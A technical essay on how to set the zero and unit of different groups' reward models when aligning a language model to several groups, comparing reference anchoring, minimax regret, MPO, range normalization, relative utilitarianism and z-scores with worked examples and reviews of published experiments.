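A language model has no fixed list of responses, and the minimum reward over every possible text would fall on some string of nonsense, where the reward model is least reliable. Developers can take the minimum over a sample of responses instead, but it falls as the sample grows. If a group's rewards follow a normal distribution, the expected minimum is 1.5 standard deviations below the mean for 10 responses and 3.2 for 1,000. With standard deviations like those of A and B under the reference policy (3.5 and 0.39), the larger sample would lower A's zero by about 6 and B's by about 0.7, which would make A look better off relative to B.

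### The average response of a model or of human writers

Setting the zero at the group's average reward under the reference policy gives

r̃_k(x, y) = r_k(x, y) − E_{y′∼π_ref}[r_k(x, y′)].

A group's reward is then its gain over the model before preference training, and the groups count as equally well off with that model. In the example the averages are 0.5 for A and 0.4 for B, so A's rewards become 3.5, 2.5, −0.5 and −5.5, and B's become −0.4, 0.1, 0.6 and −0.3. Response b has the highest minimum, with 2.5 for A and 0.1 for B. It would win whatever units each group's rewards were in, because it is the only response that both groups prefer to an average one from the reference policy.

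Reference anchoring guarantees that no group ends up worse off than under the reference policy, as measured by that group's own reward model. The reference policy gives every group a gain of exactly 0 and has no KL penalty, so the best policy must score at least 0 on the penalized objective. Each group's expected gain is then at least β times the policy's KL divergence from the reference, which is never negative. In practice, the guarantee depends on the quality of the reward models and the optimization.

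The average is also easy to estimate, because the averaged max-min objective needs only one number per group. For a group with A's spread, four responses to each of 1,000 prompts would be enough to estimate that number to within about 0.06.

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025) report in *MPO* that most work on several objectives adjusts rewards relative to a baseline of human-written answers. This assumes the groups are equally satisfied with those answers. If the writers share group A's tastes, group B's rewards for their answers are low, and subtracting that low baseline makes B look better off than it is.

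Other uses of the zero need a separate value for each prompt. *Transforming and Combining Rewards* is one case: *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) replaces the reward by

log σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x)),

which is nearly a straight line well below the reference reward r_ref(x) and nearly flat well above it. If r_ref is too high, the transformation has almost no effect, and if it is too low, training stops improving a response too early. A single constant for all prompts is not meaningful, so the method sets r_ref(x) from responses that the model generates for that prompt. In an experiment on helpfulness, neither subtracting r_ref nor the log-sigmoid step improved the model by itself.

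After such a transformation, the choice of zero can change which response is best even under a sum. In the example, the sum of the transformed rewards is largest for c if each group's zero is its worst response, for b if it is the reference average, and for a if it is the group's best response. Without the transformation, a has the largest sum in all three cases.

### One fixed response, such as a refusal

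A developer could instead use the same response y₀ as the zero for everybody, for instance a refusal to answer:

r̃_k(x, y) = r_k(x, y) − r_k(x, y₀).

Using a refusal's reward as the zero takes only one extra reward per prompt, if annotators compared refusals with other responses. The choice has some intuitive appeal because a refusal gives every user the same thing, but users may not be equally badly off with one. Someone who needs a medication dose loses more than someone who asked out of curiosity, and a third person may think the model should refuse.

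The fixed response scores 0 for every group, so on a single prompt another response can beat it only if every group prefers that response. In the example, a, b and c each win when used as the zero, but d loses to c. If the fixed response is a refusal and one group likes it best, no other response can beat it, however much the other groups want an answer. The averaged objective is less rigid because it allows trade-offs between prompts.

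### The group's best response: minimax regret

Regret is how far a group's reward falls short of the best it could have had. Setting the zero there gives

r̃_k(x, y) = r_k(x, y) − max_y′ r_k(x, y′),

so every reward is zero or negative, and maximizing the smallest one means minimizing the largest regret. Groups count as equally well off when each has its favourite response.

In the example, A's regrets for a, b, c and d are 0, 1, 4 and 9, and B's are 1, 0.5, 0 and 0.9. Responses a and b tie with a largest regret of 1, for B under a and for A under b. Without a KL penalty, a policy that produces a with probability 1/3 and b with probability 2/3 does better than either response alone, with an expected regret of 0.67 for both groups.

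Chidambaram and colleagues argue for minimax regret using an example with two users and three responses. User 1's rewards are 0, 0.01 and 0.02, and user 2's are 0, 10 and 1. Each user's worst response already has a reward of zero. The max-min rule picks the third response, which raises user 1's reward by 0.01 compared with the second but lowers user 2's by 9. Minimax regret picks the second, where the largest regret is only 0.01, for user 1.

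This argument holds only if the users' rewards are in comparable units, because otherwise user 1's small rewards are not evidence of near-indifference. If user 1 cares a great deal but chooses almost at random, user 1's rewards should be multiplied by some large number. If that number is above 100, the max-min rule also picks the second response, and if it is above 900, minimax regret switches to the third. In the four-response example, even a slight rescaling of B's rewards breaks the tie, in favour of b if the multiplier is between 1 and 8 and in favour of a if it is less than 1.

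The anchors differ most when a group, say B, gives every response the same reward. If the zero is B's worst response or the reference average, B's reward is 0 under every policy, so the minimum can never exceed 0. Moving away from the reference policy then adds a KL penalty without raising the minimum, so the reference policy is optimal. If the zero is B's best response, B has no regret under any policy, and training follows A's preferences alone. Regret therefore handles indifferent groups much better, as long as the indifference is real and not the result of members' opposite preferences cancelling out.

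Anchoring to a group's best response is sensitive to errors in that response's score. If A's reward model overrates a by 1, A's regret under b rises to 2 and a wins outright. Trained policies tend to produce responses that a reward model overrates, and each such error makes the group look worse off under every other response.

### Computing regret without reward models

Chidambaram and colleagues replace the best response with something they can obtain by training. For each group k they train a policy π_k on that group's preferences, using DPO, and use its average reward as the zero. Since β log(π_k/π_ref) equals the group's reward up to a constant for each prompt, and regret is a difference between two rewards on the same prompt, the constant cancels. The regret of group k under another group's policy π_j is

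β E_{y∼π_k}[log(π_k/π_ref)] − β E_{y∼π_j}[log(π_k/π_ref)].

They then look for the mixture of the trained policies that makes the largest group regret as small as possible, counting a negative regret as zero. Each of the mixture's answers comes from one group's policy, chosen at random with fixed weights. In the example at β = 1, the weights are 88% for A's policy and 12% for B's, and each group's regret is 0.37.

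In the version published in 2026, Chidambaram and colleagues tested the lightweight form of this method on two datasets with simulated annotators. One used national polls from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, and the other used synthetic personalities.

| Method | Largest regret, national polls | Largest regret, personalities |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret mixture | 1.73 | 3.44 |
| Equal mixture of the policies | 3.54 | 6.26 |
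| One DPO policy for everybody | 3.18 | 4.14 |

The method reduced the quantity it was designed to reduce. The table has no row for max-min training on rewards, so it doesn't show which anchor serves the groups better. The weights also may not have been optimal. On the polls, three groups had no positive regret while the fourth had 1.73, so giving slightly more weight to the fourth group's own policy should have lowered the maximum. Perhaps the regrets estimated when choosing the weights differed from those in the final evaluation.

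### MPO: subtracting the best that training could achieve

Wang and colleagues warn that, without normalization, a reward model with the lowest scores throughout can take over max-min training. Their method, Mixing Preference Optimization (MPO), uses the operator

P(r)(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log E_{y′∼π_ref}[exp(r(x, y′)/β)].

The subtracted term, which appeared earlier in the derivation of the best policy for a summed reward, is the highest value of E[r] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) that any policy can reach. MPO therefore sets a group's zero at the best result of training for that group alone, with the KL penalty included.

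This term approaches the reference average when β is very large, because the penalty keeps the policy close to the reference, and approaches the reward of the group's best response when β is very small, because the penalty has little effect. At β = 1 in the example, the term is 2.94 for A, whose average is 0.5 and maximum is 4, and 0.48 for B, whose average is 0.4 and maximum is 1. A developer who changes β to control the policy's distance from the reference therefore also changes the comparison between groups.

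The zero has a simple consequence for the objective. Group k's own optimal policy is

π_k(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(P(r_k)(x, y)/β),

so P(r_k) = β log(π_k/π_ref). Substituting this into group k's penalized objective gives

E_π[P(r_k)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)
= β E_π[log(π_k/π_ref) − log(π/π_ref)]
= −β KL(π ‖ π_k).

This is zero if π is the policy that group k would have chosen and negative otherwise. Maximizing the minimum over groups therefore minimizes the policy's largest divergence from any group's own policy. The amount β KL(π ‖ π_k) is also the group's regularized regret, which is its best attainable value of the penalized objective minus its value under π. So although Wang and colleagues present MPO as a form of max-min training, it minimizes the largest regularized regret.

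The solution is a log-linear mixture,

π*(y|x) ∝ Π_k π_k(y|x)^{λ_k},

where the λ_k are again the max-min weights, which now minimize

E_x[log Σ_y Π_k π_k(y|x)^{λ_k}].

Wang and colleagues train one policy per objective, then keep the policies fixed and search for the weights. At each step they draw a prompt, sample 40 responses from the reference policy, estimate how the expression above changes with each weight, and adjust the weights. This needs no further reinforcement learning. The drawback is that generating an answer requires keeping every policy with positive weight in memory.

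A policy's probabilities always sum to 1, so the normalized rewards of one group can't all lie below those of another. Wang and colleagues warn about this case, prove that the operator rules it out, and conclude that the operator puts the rewards on a shared scale. When two groups want different policies, both always receive some weight, because one group's ideal policy has zero regret for that group and positive regret for the other.

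But the operator fixes only the zero. If B's rewards double, B's own policy concentrates more on B's favourites, and the same compromise lies farther from it. In the example at β = 1, MPO gives A a weight of 0.39 and produces response a 43% of the time, b 39%, c 17% and d 1%. Multiplying B's rewards by 4 changes these percentages to 24%, 44%, 31% and less than 1%, so b replaces a as the most likely response.

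The table compares four ways to set the zero. The zero set at the best single response leaves out the KL penalty, and the last two columns include it, with β = 1.

| Zero at | Zero for A | Zero for B | Best single response | Trained policy: a, b, c, d | Weight on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst response | −5 | 0 | c | 15%, 25%, 42%, 17% | 0 |
| Reference average | 0.5 | 0.4 | b | 16%, 26%, 41%, 16% | 0.02 |
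| Best result of training (MPO) | 2.94 | 0.48 | b | 43%, 39%, 17%, 1% | 0.39 |
| Best response | 4 | 1 | a or b | 54%, 37%, 8%, <1% | 0.58 |

With the penalty, setting the zero at the worst response or at the reference average leads to almost the same policy, although the two zeros lead to different choices of a single response. B's rewards vary so little that B can't gain much from any policy near the reference. With the zero at the reference average, both groups gain only about 0.16, and A misses most of the gain it could have had. The policy still produces d 16% of the time, because removing d would help B little and increase the penalty.

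MPO avoids that result but lacks the guarantee that reference anchoring provides. B's expected reward under the MPO policy is 0.36, down from 0.40 under the untrained model, while A's rises from 0.5 to 2.82. Minimizing regret can require lowering one group's reward when the other group has more to gain, measured in whatever units the reward models use.

An indifferent group still influences MPO but doesn't stop it from changing the policy. If B gives every response the same reward, B's own policy is the reference policy, and MPO treats that as B's preference. Response a then has a probability of 50% under MPO, compared with 72% under A's own policy.

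### How MPO performed

Wang and colleagues first trained LLaMA 3.2-3B, another of Meta's open models, to write film reviews. One set of preferences favoured positive sentiment and the other favoured brevity. The search found a weight of 0.386 for sentiment (its closeness to the example's 0.39 is a coincidence), which did better on MPO's objective than weights of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. This comparison checks the optimization but doesn't test whether the zero is fair.

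The larger test used Qwen 2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, and three objectives: helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. Wang and colleagues split a dataset of dialogues into three equal parts and trained one policy on each with DPO. They compared MPO with max-min training on z-scored rewards and with Reward Soups, which averages the single-objective models with equal weights. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judged the answers against those of the untrained model. The table gives the percentage of wins, not counting ties.

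| β | Method | Helpful | Harmless | Humorous | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | MPO | 46.3 | 53.1 | 54.1 | 46.3 |
| 0.1 | Max-min, z-scored | 44.6 | 56.1 | 51.4 | 44.6 |
| 0.1 | Reward Soups | 44.8 | 59.4 | 56.4 | 44.8 |
| 0.5 | MPO | 54.9 | 53.1 | 57.1 | 53.1 |
| 0.5 | Max-min, z-scored | 46.1 | 53.8 | 54.8 | 46.1 |
| 0.5 | Reward Soups | 51.9 | 53.7 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

MPO has the highest minimum at both values of β. It leads max-min training by 7 points at β = 0.5 and by 1.7 points at β = 0.1, where every method is less helpful than the untrained model.

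The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of normalization, because the methods differ in many other ways. The max-min run used PPO and three existing reward models, two of them based on the much smaller GPT-2, while MPO used policies trained with DPO on the dialogue data. A weak reward model or an unstable PPO run could explain the gap even if both methods had used the same zero. Reward Soups, which doesn't compare reward levels, also beat max-min training on the lowest win rate in both settings.

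The weights also seem inconsistent with the win rates. At β = 0.1, MPO gave the humour policy almost no weight. Wang and colleagues say this is because the harmlessness policy already had a high enough humour reward. But that policy won only 46.3% of the humour comparisons, and the helpfulness policy won 39.1%. MPO, which was essentially a mixture of those two, won 54.1%. A mixture can behave differently from its components, but the judges' verdicts may also be noisy or measure something other than the reward.

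At β = 0.5, each of the three policies seems to contribute something. Removing the helpfulness policy lowered the helpfulness reward from 0.05 standard deviations above the untrained model's average to 0.11 below it. The other two rewards also fell below the untrained model's average when their policies were removed. However, many choices of weights would give similar figures.

With a KL penalty, every choice of zero leads to a log-linear mixture of the same single-group policies, and only the weights differ. Researchers could therefore run a much cleaner test with the same materials by keeping the policies fixed, calculating the weights for several anchors, and asking members of each group to compare the resulting models. Reference anchoring would require only one more average per group, because group k's average normalized reward under the reference policy is −β KL(π_ref ‖ π_k).

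### When the reference model already favours one group

Reference anchoring treats the groups as equally well off under the reference model. Critics can object that this is often false, because some people wrote far more of the model's training text and examples than others, so it may already answer the way group A likes. Measuring gains from that point ignores A's advantage, and a rule that then equalizes gains preserves it.

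In the example, this effect can change which response wins. With the uniform reference policy, reference anchoring picks b. If the reference policy instead produces response a 90% of the time and the other three equally often, the average rewards become 3.53 for A and 0.05 for B. Response b would then leave A 0.53 below its average, while a would leave B only 0.05 below its own, so a wins. If the reference policy produces c 90% of the time, c wins. The groups' preferences are the same in all three cases, but in the last two, the group that the reference policy already favoured keeps its favourite response.

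One reply is that the status quo has a legitimate role. A group is more likely to accept a shared model if training can't leave it worse off than before, and bargaining theory similarly starts from what happens if the parties fail to agree. This reply is strongest when the groups have been using the reference model, and weaker when the reference is an intermediate model that nobody outside the company has seen.

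Another reply is to keep the method and change the anchor. Hao and colleagues stress that the anchor policy is separate from the reference policy in the penalty and serves only to select one reward function from many equivalent ones. Developers could keep π_ref in the KL penalty and set the zero at, say, a collection of answers to which each group contributed equally. The method would then treat the groups as equally well off with that collection, an assumption that is easier to defend if they helped write it. But the penalty would still pull the policy toward the reference model, so that model's initial bias would lose only part of its influence.

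Using regret doesn't fully avoid the objection either. If the reference policy produces response a 90% of the time, even B's own policy at β = 1 produces response c only 8% of the time, compared with 42% when the reference is uniform. MPO's zero for B drops from 0.48 to 0.08. B's regret is now small partly because the penalty keeps even B's own policy from often producing what B wants, and MPO doesn't count that loss. Setting the zero at B's best response, whatever its probability under the reference policy, would count the loss, but developers would first have to find that response.

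## Setting the unit by range: relative utilitarianism and its egalitarian counterpart

Anchoring gives each group's rewards a zero but leaves their unit open, so multiplying B's rewards by 4 still changes MPO's policy. Range normalization fixes the zero and the unit together by giving each group's worst response a 0 and its best a 1:

r̂_k(y) = (r_k(y) − min r_k) / (max r_k − min r_k).

A constant added to all of a group's rewards cancels in both differences, and a positive factor cancels in the ratio. Two groups with the same utilities therefore get the same normalized rewards, even if one group's annotators chose more carelessly throughout. But the method assumes that the distance from worst to best matters equally for every group.

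Relative utilitarianism ranks options by the sum of these normalized utilities. Dhillon and Mertens (1999) named the rule and gave it an axiomatic basis in *Relative Utilitarianism*. Relative egalitarianism ranks options by the smallest normalized utility instead. The exact version, which Sprumont (2013) characterizes in *On relative egalitarianism*, is leximin, so the next-lowest normalized utility breaks ties.

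The table applies both rules to the example, first with all four responses and then without d.

| Response | A | B | Sum | Minimum | A, without d | B, without d | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| b | 0.889 | 0.5 | 1.389 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| c | 0.556 | 1 | 1.556 | 0.556 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| d | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | – | – | – | – |

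With all four responses, the sum and the minimum both select c, and A is worst off, at 0.556 compared with 1 for B. Removing d changes both selections to b, even though neither rule had selected d.

### A link to bargaining

For two groups and a policy that can mix responses, relative egalitarianism is close to the bargaining solution that Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed in 1975. Their solution gives each party the same fraction of the largest gain it could get over the outcome without an agreement. If each group would get its worst response without an agreement, this is the max-min rule on range-normalized rewards. In the example, the rule mixes 53% b and 47% c, which gives both groups a normalized reward of 0.733.

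If the groups keep the reference policy when they fail to agree, their gains are measured from its average rewards, 0.5 for A and 0.4 for B. A can get at most 3.2 without B falling below 0.4, and B can get at most 0.92 without A falling below 0.5. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is then 65% b and 35% c, which gives each group 53% of its largest possible gain. Changing the zero or unit of either group's reward does not change this solution, and d affects it only through the reference averages.

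Peitler and Schlag prove that no planner who ranks lotteries by expected utility could arrive at this solution. Like the minimum, which Harsanyi's theorem excludes for the same reason, it can rank a coin flip above both of its outcomes. They propose adding the two fractions instead, while still excluding any option that leaves a party worse off than no agreement. With the reference policy as the no-agreement outcome, that rule selects b alone.

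### Where the equal ranges come from

Harsanyi's theorem does not determine the weights in the sum, even when each utility is scaled from 0 to 1. Relative utilitarianism adds the claim that the weights on this scale are equal.

Dhillon and Mertens derive the claim from weakened versions of Arrow's conditions. They explain that the main change is to drop the part of Arrow's independence condition that prevents a ranking from responding to the strength of preferences. *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (Brandl, 2020) illustrates this restriction with an example in which one person's utilities for three options are 1, 0 and α, and another's are 0, 1 and α. Under Arrow's condition, the third option must have the same rank whether α is 0.01 or 0.99, since each person orders the options the same way.

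The replacement axiom, independence of redundant alternatives, requires that preferences about redundant options not affect how the planner ranks the rest. An option is redundant if there is a lottery over the other options that everyone considers exactly as good. Response d isn't redundant, because no lottery over a, b and c is as bad for A as d is, so the axiom allows d to influence the choice between b and c.

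The proof by Peitler and Schlag shows how equality enters. In the example, suppose the only available responses are a, which is A's best and B's worst, and an imaginary response e, which is B's best and A's worst, with rewards of −5 for A and 1 for B. If the two groups exchange preferences, anonymity requires the planner to rank a and e as before. But this exchange is equivalent to swapping the names of the two responses, so any reason to rank a above e becomes a reason to rank e above a. The planner must therefore be indifferent between them, which means A's 9 units from worst to best count exactly as much as B's single unit.

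Another axiom extends this rate of 9 to 1 to the original list. Adding or removing a response must not change the ranking of the others if each group considers that response as good as some lottery over the others. The lottery can differ between groups. Responses b, c and d meet this condition, so they can be added to the list. Response e can then be removed, because d is just as bad for A and c is just as good for B. Without d, e could not be removed, and the rate of 9 to 1 would not apply to a, b and c.

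So the axiom that fixes equal ranges is anonymity, in a setting where the planner knows only the groups' preferences. Many people would accept it as plain impartiality, but someone who thinks a planner should consider differences in what would happen to the groups has a good reason to reject it. For example, A's worst response could get someone killed while B's worst is merely dull, and exchanging the groups' preferences would not change those outcomes.

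Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, split the argument into smaller steps. They ask how much of the probability of one person's best option a planner would give up for a given increase in the probability of another's best, when each shift comes at the expense of that person's worst option. Three axioms force this exchange rate to be one to one:

- Separability: the rate between two people depends only on their own preferences. A planner can't give someone extra weight for having unusual tastes, as a policy of protecting minorities might.
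- Invariance: the rate doesn't change when people change their minds only about redundant options. Together with separability, this makes each person's weight constant, so a planner can't discount people for what they prefer, however bad their taste.
- Anonymity: the constant weights are the same for everyone.

Their theorem needs at least three people and more than six times as many options as people, and it doesn't cover some combinations of preferences. A language model has enough possible responses to meet the condition on options, but the theorem doesn't apply when there are only two groups. Börgers and Choo also report errors in an earlier theorem that Dhillon published alone in 1998, and don't know whether it can be repaired. They find one false claim in Dhillon and Mertens's joint paper, that a weak monotonicity condition implies separability. Without a further continuity assumption,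 Dhillon and Mertens's axioms would allow a person's weight to depend on how many others have the same preferences.

Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, derive equal weights without imagining any change in people's preferences. They measure how strongly someone prefers one option to another by a difference in the probability of getting that person's best option rather than their worst. A's preference for b over c has strength 0.889 − 0.556 = 0.333, and B's preference for c over b has strength 0.5. Their impartiality axiom says that when two people disagree with equal strength and everyone else is indifferent, the planner is indifferent. The axiom comes close to assuming the conclusion, and Karni and Weymark openly present it as a normative judgment. Reward models can't supply this measure of strength directly, because annotators don't choose between gambles.

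Two other derivations give the endpoints more meaning. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (Gonczarowski and Segev, 2026) describes how Karni, in 1998, based comparisons on an earlier impartiality axiom, in a setting where different people can receive different outcomes. Segal, in 2000, considered how to divide a bundle of goods when some or all of it may remain unallocated. Everyone's worst outcome in that setting is to receive nothing, which is at least the same event for all, whereas the worst responses of A and B are different texts that share only their rank.

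### How a response nobody would choose changes the result

Whoever draws up the list of responses can influence the outcome. Adding d shrinks A's normalized gap between b and c from 0.75 to 0.333, while B's gap stays at 0.5. An ally of B could therefore weaken A's influence by adding responses that A detests, even if B dislikes them too. Arrow saw this problem in 1951, and Gonczarowski and Segev quote him calling the rule "extremely unsatisfactory".

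Dhillon and Mertens avoid the problem by assuming a list broad enough to include everyone's best and worst conceivable options, so nobody can stretch a range further. Peitler and Schlag derive two rules that differ in which options set each person's range. The menu-contingent rule uses only the options that are available, while the setting-contingent rule uses every option that could have been available. If a safety filter blocks response d, the menu-contingent rule ignores d and selects b, while the setting-contingent rule still counts d and selects c. Peitler and Schlag recommend the menu-contingent rule for bargaining, where people would never agree to certain outcomes, and the setting-contingent rule for public policy. They warn that a planner who is allowed to tailor the context to each case could justify almost any choice.

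Gonczarowski and Segev propose a different fix, which keeps every response on the list but takes each person's range only over the Pareto frontier. An option or lottery is on the frontier if no alternative makes one person better off without making another worse off. Both groups prefer b to d, so d is off the frontier, which leaves a, b and c. A's range is then 4 instead of 9, and A's normalized rewards are 1, 0.75, 0 and −1.25. The sum selects b even with d on the list, and adding more dominated responses wouldn't change that.

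With two groups, the frontier range is the amount a group would lose if the other group got its favourite response instead. A would lose 4 by getting c instead of a, and B would lose 1 by getting a instead of c. This no longer holds with three or more groups, because a compromise between two of them can be worse for the third than either of their favourites.

Even with this repair, a tiny change in one reward can change the winner. If B's reward for d were 0.99, c would still dominate d, and b would win. If it were 1.01, d would be B's favourite response and part of the frontier, so A's range would jump back to 9 and c would win. These two values differ by 0.02, which corresponds to B's annotators picking one response over the other 50.5% of the time instead of 50%, a difference that no realistic set of comparisons could detect.

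This dependence is still more sensible than the original one, because a response that some group likes best is part of the conflict between groups, while a response that everyone would reject is not. In Gonczarowski and Segev's system, the change comes from one axiom, which says that removing options must leave the differences between the remaining ones unchanged as long as each person's best option and worst undominated option stay the same. If the axiom instead refers to each person's worst option, dominated or not, the same derivation gives relative utilitarianism.

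### Finding the best and worst of endless responses

These theorems assume a finite list of options, or at least known bounds. With a language model, developers have to estimate each group's range from a sample of responses, and the estimate widens as the sample grows. For normally distributed rewards, it is about twice as wide with 1,000 responses as with 10. If both groups' rewards are normally distributed, using the larger sample doesn't change the balance between the groups, but it roughly halves the normalized rewards, which has the same effect on training as doubling β.

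The balance does change when a sample occasionally includes a response that is terrible for one group. Suppose 1% of the reference model's responses are as bad for A as d, and the rest resemble a, b or c. A sample of 10 includes at least one of these terrible responses 10% of the time, and a sample of 100 does so 63% of the time. When a sample includes one, A's range is 9 and c has the largest sum. Otherwise, A's range is 4 and b has the largest sum. The number of samples, which most developers would choose based on computing cost, therefore affects how often B's preference prevails.

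Errors in the reward models also distort range normalization, because the highest-scoring response in a large sample is usually one that the model overrates. If the errors vary as much as the true rewards, and both follow normal distributions, half of the top response's lead over the average is error. The errors widen the measured range, so normalization scales the group's true rewards down by 29% compared with those of a group whose model makes no errors. Small groups are likely to lose the most, because their models learn from few comparisons.

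As with regret, overrating a group's favourite response can change which response wins. Suppose A's model overrates a by 5, giving it a reward of 9. A's range becomes 14, and its normalized rewards for b and c fall to 0.571 and 0.357. The sum still selects c, and A's gap between b and c shrinks to 0.214. The minimum switches from c to b because A now appears to do badly under c.

The bottom of the range is no more reliable, since A's reward for d could easily have come out as −4. At −4, b and c tie under the minimum, and at any higher value b wins. Range normalization therefore takes its unit from the gap that Bradley–Terry data measure least accurately.

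A simple precaution is to use percentiles instead of the extremes, for instance by setting the 5th percentile at 0 and the 95th at 1. For normally distributed rewards, these percentiles are 3.3 standard deviations apart regardless of how many responses the developer samples, and one overrated response hardly moves them. However, rare disasters also have almost no effect on the unit, even though a group may have good reason to fear them.

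### One range per prompt, or one per group

The discussion so far has involved only one prompt. With many prompts, a developer can either compute each group's range for each prompt, so that the group's best response to every prompt scores 1, or use one unit per group for all prompts.

Using a separate range for each prompt is easy and removes all the offsets, but it gives every disagreement the same weight. Suppose two prompts are equally common, and each has one response that A prefers and one that B prefers. If the first asks about a drug dose, which matters a great deal to A and little to B, and the second asks for a birthday greeting, the two disagreements still count equally.

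| Prompt | Fitted gap, A | Fitted gap, B | Range per prompt, A | Range per prompt, B | One unit per group, A | One unit per group, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug dose | 8 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1.88 | 0.67 |
| Greeting | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.12 | 1.33 |

With a separate range for each prompt, every gap becomes 1. All four ways of choosing the two responses then have the same sum, including the one where B gets its preferred dose and A its preferred greeting. With one unit per group, the sum is highest when A gets its preferred dose and B its preferred greeting, and so is the averaged minimum if the policy must choose one response per prompt.

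Normalizing by the per-prompt range discards information about how much a group cares about one prompt relative to another. A's choices are evidence that A cares more about the dose than about the greeting, provided A's annotators were about equally consistent on both prompts. This evidence requires no comparison between A and B, so objections to such comparisons don't justify discarding it.

The single unit needs some care, though. Taking the highest and lowest reward over all prompts would be a mistake, because each prompt has its own arbitrary offset. If there were two prompts with the rewards of the main example, and A's rewards on the second happened to be 20 higher, A's range would be 29 instead of 9. To avoid this, a developer can treat whole policies as the options. A group's best policy gives its favourite response to every prompt, and its worst policy gives its least favourite,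 so the range is

E_x[max_y r_k(x, y) − min_y r_k(x, y)].

The offsets cancel within each prompt. For the dose and the greeting, this average is 4.25 for A and 0.75 for B. Dividing by it gives the last two columns of the table.

The mix of prompts now affects the unit. If 90% of prompts concern drug doses and 10% greetings, the average range becomes 7.25 for A and 0.55 for B. On a dose prompt, A's normalized gap falls from 1.88 to 1.10, while B's rises from 0.67 to 0.91. A group that cares intensely about many prompts has to spread its influence over all of them, so it has less influence on each than a group with one strong concern has on that concern.

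Peitler and Schlag use a broad setting in public policy because policymakers often decide one question at a time, and measuring each person's gains on a fixed scale keeps those decisions consistent. The same reasoning applies to reward models, where using a separate range for each prompt loses that consistency.

### Do equal ranges ignore what is at stake?

The most serious objection to range normalization is that people don't always have the same amount to gain or lose. The philosopher Daniel Hausman argued in 1995 that if well-being is simply the satisfaction of preferences, the only defensible way to compare people's well-being is by where each person stands between their worst and best outcomes. He found the results so implausible that he rejected that view of well-being.

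Peitler and Schlag, who defend equal ranges, illustrate the effect with an example in dollars. A company can charge students $20 and adults $35, or charge everyone $30. Peitler and Schlag measure each group's benefit by its consumer surplus, which is the most its buyers would have been willing to pay minus what they do pay.

| | Students | Adults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surplus, separate prices | $10,000 | $61,250 | $71,250 |
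| Surplus, single price | $2,500 | $80,000 | $82,500 |
| Share of largest possible surplus, separate prices | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Share of largest possible surplus, single price | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.39 |

The single price creates $11,250 more surplus, but with equally many students and adults, the setting-contingent rule ranks separate prices higher. Peitler and Schlag consider this an advantage. The adults could compensate the students and still be better off, but in practice nobody makes them do so, and the rule gives the students' loss more weight for that reason. They add that the dollar isn't a neutral unit either, because measuring surplus in another good can change the ranking by total surplus. A critic can reply that a dollar of student surplus now counts about six times as much as a dollar of adult surplus only because students had less to gain from a low price.

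A broader range can help in some cases, such as Pearce's example of the five children. Suppose the list also contains options in which each of the first four dies, and an extra toy is worth 0.001 of their range. The four then gain a total of 0.004, while the fifth loses almost 1. The broader range helps here because every child's scale now has the same kind of disaster at the bottom. Doing the same for a language model would require prompts and responses that could do comparable harm to every group. If patients and hobbyists share a model, the worst answer the hobbyists receive may still be only annoying.

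Karni and Weymark accept that their method treats people as having the same capacity for well-being even if they don't. They cite Robbins, the critic of interpersonal comparisons, who thought the assumption of equal capacity rests on an ethical principle and not on scientific proof. In this view, the scores of 0.889 for A and 0.5 for B reflect a decision to give both groups an equal say, and don't show which group is happier. Aziz mentions the related aim of guaranteeing each person a certain fraction of the best they could have had, which suits the egalitarian version. A developer could promise that fraction to every group without claiming to know how much it is worth to them.

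Range normalization can't give an equal say to a group whose rewards are all the same, because there is no range to divide by. For a person who values all options equally, Peitler and Schlag set every option to 0. That is harmless in a sum, but a max-min rule would have to leave the group out, as it would if each group's worst response were set to zero.

Equal ranges also do not always produce equal influence. In the example, 0.556 of A's range lies between c and d, which leaves 0.444 to distinguish a, b and c, while B has its full range of 1 for the same three responses. More than half of A's influence therefore goes to opposing d, which B would never insist on. Taking ranges over the Pareto frontier removes this imbalance. Equalizing variances instead, on the view that influence depends on how much a group's rewards vary, would also reduce it.

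## Setting the unit by spread: z-scores and per-batch standardization

Range normalization takes a group's unit from its two most extreme responses. Z-scoring takes the unit from the spread of all the group's rewards:

z_k(x, y) = (r_k(x, y) − μ_k) / s_k,

where μ_k is the mean of group k's rewards over some set of responses and s_k is their standard deviation. Adding a constant to all of a group's rewards, or multiplying them by a positive number, leaves the z-scores unchanged. The method assumes that groups are equally well off with an average response, and that one standard deviation matters equally to each of them.

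In the example, with all four responses equally likely, the means are 0.5 for A and 0.4 for B, and the deviations are 3.5 and 0.394.

| Response | z-score, A | z-score, B | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1.00 | −1.02 | −0.02 | −1.02 |
| b | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.97 | 0.25 |
| c | −0.14 | 1.52 | 1.38 | −0.14 |
| d | −1.57 | −0.76 | −2.33 | −1.57 |

The sum selects c, as it did with range normalization. The minimum selects b, with B worst off, whereas with range normalization it selected c, with A worst off. The minimum's choice changes because the zeros move. The units are almost the same, since one unit of B's reward counts as much as 8.9 units of A's here and as much as 9 with equal ranges. A's average reward lies 61% of the way up its range, because d is so much worse for A than the rest, while B's average lies 40% of the way up. Moving the zero from the worst response to the average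 therefore lowers A's range-normalized rewards by 0.61 and B's by 0.40. A's reward for c falls from 0.556 to −0.056 and B's reward for b falls from 0.5 to 0.1, so b now has the higher minimum.

### Which responses supply the mean and the deviation

The standard deviation of a reward depends on how often each response occurs, so a developer who z-scores rewards has to choose a distribution of responses. The table shows how different choices affect the sum in the example. Response c wins if one of B's units is worth more than 6 of A's, response b wins if it is worth between 2 and 6, and response a wins if it is worth less than 2.

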